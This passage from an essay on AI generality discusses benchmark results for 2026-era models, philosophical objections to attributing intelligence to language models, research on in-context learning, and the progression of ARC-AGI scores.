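| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6 | 52.6 |
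| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 51.4 | 31.4 |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 41.3 | 17.9 |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.1 (part) | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Expert questions in many subjects, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2 | 65.6 |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 73.4 | 44.8 |
| Controlling simulated robots | RoboDojo Sim | 64.9 | 27.6 |
| Protein design (Mythos) | De novo binder design | 85.1 | 79.1 |
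| Cybersecurity (Mythos) | CyScenarioBench | 76.3 | 61.7 |

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. One network therefore produced every figure in the version 5.2 column. AlphaGo Zero could not have attempted any of these tests. In 2017 each test would have needed its own program, and for most of them no working program existed.

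The percentages can't be compared across rows, since finishing 41% of a set of freelance projects may be harder than finishing 89% of a set of computer tasks. The table also lacks human scores, so it is better evidence of range than of expert depth. The examples in Anthropic's announcement are better evidence of depth. During testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Few people could do any of these, and it is hard to think of anyone who could do them all.

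Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts in dozens of fields, give some idea of how fast models are improving. In a comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, a philosopher cited scores of 2% to 14% as a sign of how far models had to go. Another commenter noted that the figures were already out of date. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, with some help from tools.

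Version 5.2 also beat version 5.1 on every test that Anthropic lists. Kelly relied on the engineering rule that a designer can't optimize everything at once, which suggests that gains in some fields would bring losses in others. No losses appear here, though Anthropic chose the tests and may have trained the model separately for several of these fields. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost", because gaps remain within many tasks.

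According to one response on Leiter Reports, there may be no single thing to call general, and the lines between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with GPT-5, come from marketing. This worry seems misplaced for a network, because a fixed set of weights is as definite as the text of a book. It applies more to products. Fable's safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to other Claude models, and a model with tools can run specialist programs, which then deserve part of the credit. The breadth in the table belongs to the network and its tools, and the product most customers use is deliberately narrower.

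### If humans are not generally intelligent

Chen and colleagues only briefly defend their assumption that humans have general intelligence. They think Turing would have assumed it too, and that the opposite view is too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, in the Daily Nous comments, isn't convinced that Turing would have applied his precise idea of a universal computer to intelligence, a word Turing's 1950 paper uses only once after the title. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

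Without their assumption, Chen and colleagues can claim only that we should use the same word for the range of human abilities and for a machine's abilities when they have the same range. This is awkward for Chollet, who described humans as specialized in being human. A network that does the work of programmers, physicists and translators would also be specialized in being human, though it has neither a human body nor a human history. The word "specialized" would then be too broad to give any reason to expect limits on what a machine can do.

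However, parity holds only as far as the ranges match. Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and most jobs include some of both. What people write down also has gaps. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' published opinions give legal reasons, but judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or politics that the opinions never mention, so a model that learns from the opinions doesn't learn those grounds. Another contributor replied that developers could train a model by trial and error to weigh such considerations. That may work for law, but someone must first notice which considerations are missing.

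Kelly's forecast that no AI would be general-purpose has failed, because Fable 5.2 and its main competitors are general-purpose in any ordinary sense. Kelly also predicted that specialists would beat a generalist at each task, which is harder to judge from Anthropic's figures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on the business workflows, at 53.9%, but it is also a generalist, and Anthropic compares its model mainly with other generalists. The absence of specialists proves little, because a company is unlikely to advertise ones that beat its model.

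### Look-up tables and artificial fruit

Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behavior by describing a look-up table that would pass any typed test without being intelligent. The usual answer is that no such table could exist, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^1477 messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that if one unintelligent system could produce the right behavior, then behavior doesn't guarantee intelligence, however large that system would have to be. He adds that language models prove such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

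Maudlin is right that the example makes a conceptual point. But Maudlin's remark about language models assumes they are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute. Size also matters more than Maudlin allows, because a network that fits on a few disks cannot store a reply to every prompt. If it replies well to prompts nobody has written before, it must work out its replies from something many prompts share. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case, citing evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world like ours.

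Some responses on Leiter Reports offer a weaker version of the objection, that models only interpolate between examples they have seen. One contributor saw no reason to expect original proofs from them. Another replied that the idea is hard to apply, because inputs to a language model vary in so many ways at once that nearly every new one lies outside the examples in some respect. The two problems about black holes suggest that models can do original work, whether or not it is called interpolation.

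Maudlin also argues that how strongly behavior indicates intelligence depends on where the behavior comes from. A quick look is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been making things that merely look like fruit. Similarly, engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person or an evolved alien. When asked, Maudlin said that no performance, however good, would be convincing by itself.

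The analogy does support some caution. We interpret a person's exam result using our experience with people. That experience doesn't carry over to a machine with a different origin, so researchers have to test a model's breadth field by field. But the analogy gives no reason to doubt the results in fields already tested. Wax fruit fails when someone bites it, whereas a working electronic device has already passed the equivalent test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly accept the criticism that a method won't work, which tests can settle, but reject the demand that a system must also have been built in a particular way. If a system wrongly passes a test, they would amend the test.

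In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) extends the argument about the difference in origin. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain language models' behavior by the statistical optimization of token prediction, without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, Vannacci would require behavior that this known mechanism can't fully account for.

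No computer could meet that requirement, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism. People would also fail to meet it if neuroscience were ever complete, and it would be strange to conclude that they were therefore not intelligent. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It explains why a model produces likely text, but not why it finds a correct proof rather than a plausible wrong one that would look much the same. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

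Other critics think that a general intelligence must form its own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it spoke only when questioned. Will Conner, in the Daily Nous comments, calls this reply far too brief. A contributor to Leiter Reports argues that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing leaves the general part of intelligence to its user. Most benchmarks don't test the ability to decide what is worth doing, since they supply the task. But lacking that ability doesn't reduce the range of tasks a model can do once someone supplies them.

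These objections are all mainly about intelligence rather than breadth. Maudlin's table would be as broad as a system that communicates by typing could be, and it would refute Kelly's forecast as thoroughly as a thinking machine would.

### Measuring generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers measure how generally and reliably a model performs instead of asking how intelligent it is. They found that models' scores on puzzles meant to test intelligence poorly predicted which models people preferred and how well models performed on practical tasks.

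They separate three assumptions that people usually make together: that we want systems that do many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that a real inner capacity called intelligence produces the performance (realism). They defend only generality. To show that it doesn't depend on the other two, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains a robot for only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

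The example is less decisive than Dhar and colleagues think. Incompatible demands would be just as much of a problem for the engineer who trains a robot for all three sports. That robot is supposed to succeed by learning a representation that transfers across them, which sounds a lot like the inner capacity that Dhar and colleagues want to do without. They are more convincing when they say that an evaluator can measure the range of performance without first deciding what causes it.

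Their basic definition of a model's generality is its average score over tasks drawn from a probability distribution Q, where the score f(t) on each task t ranges from 0 to 1. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the result depends heavily on the weights Q assigns. Suppose a program scores 1 on coding and 0 on everything else, while a language model scores 0.8 on everything. If Q gives coding and nine other fields equal weight, the program gets 0.1 and the language model 0.8. If coding has 90% of the weight, the program gets 0.9 and the language model still gets 0.8.

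An average can hide very different patterns of success, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure based on difficulty. They plot a model's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely its successes are spread along that scale, and define generality as 1 divided by the spread. The measure is meant to favor a model that succeeds reliably up to some level and then fails, but it can also give a weaker model a higher score. If two models each solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and one model's limit is four times as high, that model's successes are spread more widely and its generality is an eighth of the other's.

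A simpler point about testing holds despite these problems. Developers can test a model on only a sample of tasks, so their estimate of its average over all tasks will contain some error. The error from sampling too few tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks, however many questions each task contains. (Dhar and colleagues include this error partway through a proof and then leave it out, so their final result is too optimistic.) Going from 10 tasks to 40 would halve this error, while going from 100 questions per task to 10,000 would leave it unchanged. This calculation assumes that the tasks are picked at random, but the developers who publish the scores pick their own.

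## Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

A developer can train a model for any task that somebody has thought of, so success on many tests may show only that the developer prepared the model for them. Success at a task that did not exist when training ended would be better evidence of generality. Language models can often do such tasks through in-context learning, in which they learn the task from the prompt while their weights stay the same.

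Suppose someone invents a rule for rearranging pairs of words and types three lines, leaving the last one unfinished:

- red blue → blue red blue
- cat dog → dog cat dog
- four seven →

The model continues this text as it would any other:

1. The network processes the three lines and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Almost anything could follow the last arrow if the first two lines were missing, but with them "seven" becomes very likely.
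2. The software adds "seven" to the text and runs the network again. The network now favors "four", and after that "seven" once more.
3. The most probable token is then a line break, so the answer is "seven four seven".

The first line alone doesn't settle the rule, because it also fits "put the alphabetically earlier word at both ends", which would give "four seven four". The second line excludes that rule, because "cat" comes before "dog". To answer reliably, the model has to use both examples. The network keeps no trace of the rule once the user deletes them, and the same network does a different task when given different examples.

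*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people have long considered learning from a few examples an important part of human intelligence. Older machine-learning systems failed at this, and some researchers took their failure as evidence that people learn by quickly building models from what they already know, not merely by recognizing patterns.

### GPT-3

Before 2020, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each task, changing its weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of prompt without changing any of the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100.

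| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA: questions about a passage (word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

The few-shot score on TriviaQA matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. But it is questionable evidence of learning, because the answer to one question, such as who wrote a novel, doesn't help with another, such as what the capital of Peru is. The examples probably helped by showing what form an answer should take.

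Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on words they had made up. Given a definition of "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other for several minutes". The sentence is awkward, but the model used a word it had never seen and invented a past tense for it. In another test, removing stray symbols from a word, larger models gained more from each added example than smaller ones did. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from scratch or recognizing patterns from its training, and chose terms that cover both.

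### How a fixed network can learn

Researchers have found part of the mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again.

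This takes two layers of the network, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. In the first layer, a head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B also holds information about A. When A appears again, a head in the second layer matches it to that position and retrieves B. The procedure works on random sequences of tokens, which no model could have memorized.

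*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the early evidence that induction heads matter. In small models, these heads formed during training at the same time as the models began to benefit more from context. Olsson and colleagues measured that benefit by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and found that the benefit shrank when they removed the heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in the larger Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern-matching of 1% of the induction heads hurt performance on pattern tasks about as much as removing those heads altogether.

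But literal copying can't solve the word puzzle. The two earlier arrows came before "blue" and "dog", so a head that copied whatever followed an arrow would output one of those words. The network has to represent something more abstract, such as "the second word on this line". Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads also play a major role in this broader kind of learning, but other researchers emphasize a different set of heads, whose output represents the task as a whole.

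Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, approached the problem from the other direction, by training transformers from scratch to learn one kind of rule. Each prompt contained a series of examples, in which the input was a list of 20 random numbers and the output was

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The researchers drew new coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ for every prompt, and the transformer had to predict y for a new list. Twenty examples give 20 equations in 20 unknowns, just enough to find the coefficients exactly. The best possible method is least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, and the trained transformers predicted almost as accurately on functions that were not in their training data.

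These transformers learned each function from the examples in the prompt, since they could not have stored every possible set of coefficients. But they had trained only on linear functions, so they were about as narrow as a Go program. Learning from examples does not by itself make a system general, because generality also depends on how many kinds of rule the system can learn.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

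Suppose a network has trained on only two rules, doubling a number and tripling it. If the prompt contains 4 → 8 and 5 → 10, the network only has to recognize doubling. But neither rule fits 4 → 20 and 5 → 25, so the network must work out a new one to turn 6 into 30. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses the term "true" in-context learning only for success with a rule that was not among the training tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes examples as activating the right part of the knowledge a model already has.

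A skeptic about general intelligence could accept that a model only recognizes tasks it has already learned. Such a model would have a large collection of special skills, much like Kelly's Swiss Army knife, and a good way of finding the right one.

Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found strong evidence for recognition. In one common type of task, the prompt contains several short labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a text to classify. Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones. If a model were learning the task from the labels, this should have reduced it to guessing, but accuracy barely fell. The examples helped mainly by showing the available labels, the kind of text and the answer format.

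Random labels contain no rule to learn, though, so even a good learner might disregard them and rely on what it already knew. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instead flipped the labels, so that good reviews were consistently labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". Small models kept to the labels' ordinary meanings, while large models could follow the flipped labels. Large models could also learn to use labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings are unrelated to the task.

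Earlier training still influenced larger models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared normal and flipped labels in two families of models. Even with as many examples as the prompt could hold, the models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. Recognizing a familiar task and learning from the examples evidently both contribute to performance. But reversing a familiar distinction is a much smaller task than learning a new language.

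### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a linguist's grammar book. The model also gets a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Early results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading about its rules.

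In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the letters and words of a translation match a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Length (tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
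|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of its benefit. Adding the explanations gave a small gain in one translation direction and none in the other, and Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to extra vocabulary. Translations were generally better when the prompt contained more of the test's words. A short prompt with a few well-chosen examples worked about as well as the whole book.

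The early interpretation was therefore wrong about how the model learned. But Gemini could hardly translate Kalamang without help and did far better with the examples, so it must have taken something new from the prompt, mostly vocabulary and sentences to imitate. It made some use of grammar in a different task, telling a correct sentence from a scrambled one, when the researchers supplied a list of the language's grammatical features along with the examples.

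Developers can also train a model to use such material better. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a small model dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages for a set of little-known languages and rewarded it for good translations. They then tested it on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang. Its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conventional training on correct translations instead lowered the score to 0.09. The rewarded model had apparently become better at using reference material, whatever the language, though the grammar passages were still the least useful.

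### New rules and new games

Researchers have also tested models on invented material that is unlikely to be in their training data. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts prepared 500 sets of unfamiliar material, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material. When the material was provided, the ten models tested averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

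The grading makes these results look worse than they are. Each task had about 17 criteria on average, and a model failed the task if it missed any of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Still, the mistakes were often basic. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from a software manual. It correctly refused to use a command that did not exist, but left out the safety check that the manual required.

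Extra reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at a low reasoning setting and 23.7% at a high one, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing on some kinds of task. All the models whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by prompt length did worse with longer prompts, so a model that can fit a whole book in its prompt may still not learn what is in it. The models did worst when they had to find a law in data or reason about a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. They did better when the material stated the rules.

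*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures the difference between finding rules and using them. It consists of 70 text games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games. It won 69 when the researchers added a short description of the rules and the goal, but no advice on strategy.

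That second figure is impressive evidence of generality, because one network played nearly all of these new games from a brief description. It contrasts with the Kalamang result, perhaps because a short summary of a game is easier to use than a long academic grammar, and because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much newer model. Discovering the rules was much harder for that model, as the first figure shows. Claude Opus 5 did better, winning 50 games without being given the rules. At least one person beat each game on the first try, but the researchers recruited some players from puzzle-solving communities, so we can't infer from this how an average person would do.

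*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether players, including ordinary college students, improve with practice at 20 text games. The games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players attempted each game five or ten times. A score of 100 equals the game's reference score, which is usually the best possible.

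| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, past attempts in the prompt | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, past attempts removed | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Opus 5.5 learned these games far better than the average student. It fell slightly short of the best humans, but that row combines the results of the top player in each game, out of 21 to 30, so no single person achieved it. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, who, unlike the AI agents, could not write programs to analyze the games. The last two rows show that Opus 5 improved only when its prompt included the record of its earlier attempts.

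Some of what the models learned still helped when the details of a game changed, so they had not only memorized winning moves. In half of the games, details such as the characters or the menu changed between attempts while the underlying rule stayed the same. Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt in these games, compared with 4.1 when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per attempt, compared with 4.9. Weaker agents sometimes chose a dish from a new menu because a dish in the same position had worked before.

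Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports a less favorable result. Models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex and fairly obscure game, and showed little evidence of improvement. They could take notes on their attempts, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains, but the notes may be part of the problem. In one of the games that Li and colleagues tested, an agent failed to combine two gems, then wrote a rule against a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record can go back and correct such a mistake. The games also differ in complexity, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Epoch AI tested, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

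### Is learning from a prompt just another specialty?

Someone who agrees with Chollet could reply that in-context learning is a specialized skill. Text is full of lists, glossaries and worked exercises, and a network that can pick up the pattern partway through one of these will predict the rest of it better. On this view, a language model is like the transformers that learned linear functions, but it specializes in the patterns of text instead.

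This is probably right about where the ability comes from, but the ability is unusually broad for a specialty. It covers invented words, games that defy common sense and, to some extent, a language that was missing from the training data. It may also explain how Chinchilla compressed images. Unlike a Swiss Army knife, which has a fixed set of tools, these models can do tasks that nobody specifically equipped them for. The skeptic can add that the new games consist of familiar parts, such as menus, keys and bosses, which the model only has to recombine. But people also learn new games by relating them to things they know, and we still count that as learning.

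The contrast between the last two rows of the table is a more serious problem for a claim of human-like generality. A person who learns a game usually still knows something about it the next month. A language model loses what it learned from a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless another part of the system stores a record and supplies it again. Even then, models use long records less reliably than short ones. It's also unclear how to count the enormous amount of training that comes before the first example in a prompt. This matters a great deal if you judge intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which the ARC-AGI puzzles try to measure.

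## Efficiency: intelligence as how quickly a system acquires new skills

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, denied in 2017 that general intelligence exists, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) he proposed a way to measure it. He wrote that general intelligence is "not a binary property" and that a system can have more or less of it, over a wider or narrower range of tasks. He also acknowledged that the problems we meet in our universe are not the uniform mix that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes.

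He still thought people were highly specialized, and compared the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna. They can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but they could not survive in most of the universe. The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Yudkowsky could have agreed with nearly all of this. The remaining problem was how to compare one limited mind with another.

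### Why skill can mislead

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and whatever enabled them to learn it would have helped them learn many other things. Playing chess well doesn't show that a program has a similar ability to learn, because its programmers may have supplied the skill.

According to Chollet, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by providing unlimited training data. He concluded that skill at a task known in advance is no evidence of intelligence, however hard the task is for people. He judges intelligence by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to rank systems by how fast they adapt.

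Chollet's full formula averages over every course of training that would bring the system to the required skill. Without that complication, the contribution of one task is

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.

- Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task.
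- Skill is the average score on fresh test problems once learning has ended.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, even given the system's priors and the simplest rule that fits the training problems.

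Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose the learner sees −0.75 labeled "no" and 0.15 labeled "yes". The simplest rule that fits is "yes if the number is above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, where the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Legg and Hutter's measure gave more weight to simple environments, whereas Chollet's gives the most credit for tasks where the simplest explanation of past data predicts new cases poorly.

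Suppose three programs learn the same new card game and become equally good at it. The numbers are invented, and the value of the task is 1.

| Program | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.13 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

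The three programs would do equally well in a tournament, but the fast learner's score is nearly eight times the slow learner's. The third program hardly needed to practice, and it scores lowest because it had so little left to learn.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and said other definitions might be just as valid. The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy, though he thought someone could add them.

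### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition with a practical substitute, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, every shape might slide down until it hits something.

The puzzles are meant to keep priors and experience low for everyone. Each has its own rule, so nobody can practice for it directly. They assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, the expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with. None requires words, cultural symbols or school knowledge. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition based on the tests.

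In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles. Three months later ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same format but used puzzles chosen so that a program could not easily solve them by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

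ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about an unfamiliar problem when all the information is already there. In a game, the player has to gather the information. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

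The scoring also changed, so that a player loses credit for taking more actions than people need, even if it finishes the game. To score 100%, it must complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the baseline is probably a little better than a typical person would manage.

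### Under 1% in March, 100% in November

The latest model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the November figures for the standard test setup, which come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date | Model | Test | Score | Setup or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | |
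| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% | Standard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard, $26,098 in total |
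| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Adapted, $18,817 in total |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Standard |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Adapted |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | Standard |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, gave a slightly lower figure of 79% for Fable 5.2. The ARC Prize table lists the model at 97.72%, apparently with an adapted setup.

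Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came partly from building software around the models. In December 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) listed Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, a startup called Poetiq was already scoring 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) treats that result as another example of a test that stopped being hard once companies targeted it. Entrants in the yearly competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that their best score on the private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

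Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for only a few months longer. In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models kept making the same three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Both models scored below 1%. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in score in July to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. During the test, Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

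The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the adapted one.

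GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning. The lower scores seem to reflect trouble keeping track more than an inability to work out the rules. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats all companies' models alike and because the foundation believes a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

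Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. In the adapted setup at the highest level of reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected that a model might eventually finish the games but would need far more exploration than a person.

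Hiring people is still cheap. The testers earned about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed. Chollet's formula does not include cost efficiency, but the foundation plots cost against score on its leaderboard and calls minimal use of resources part of "true intelligence".

I know of no statement by Chollet about the Astra result, but he reviewed the foundation's analysis before publication. The analysis calls the result a major milestone and says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that ability. They are short and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took much the same view in *Hot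 take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive but thought the main question was how robust its ability to model new situations would prove.

### The words a child hears

The action counts begin when the game begins. They leave out everything the model read beforehand, which is a great deal.

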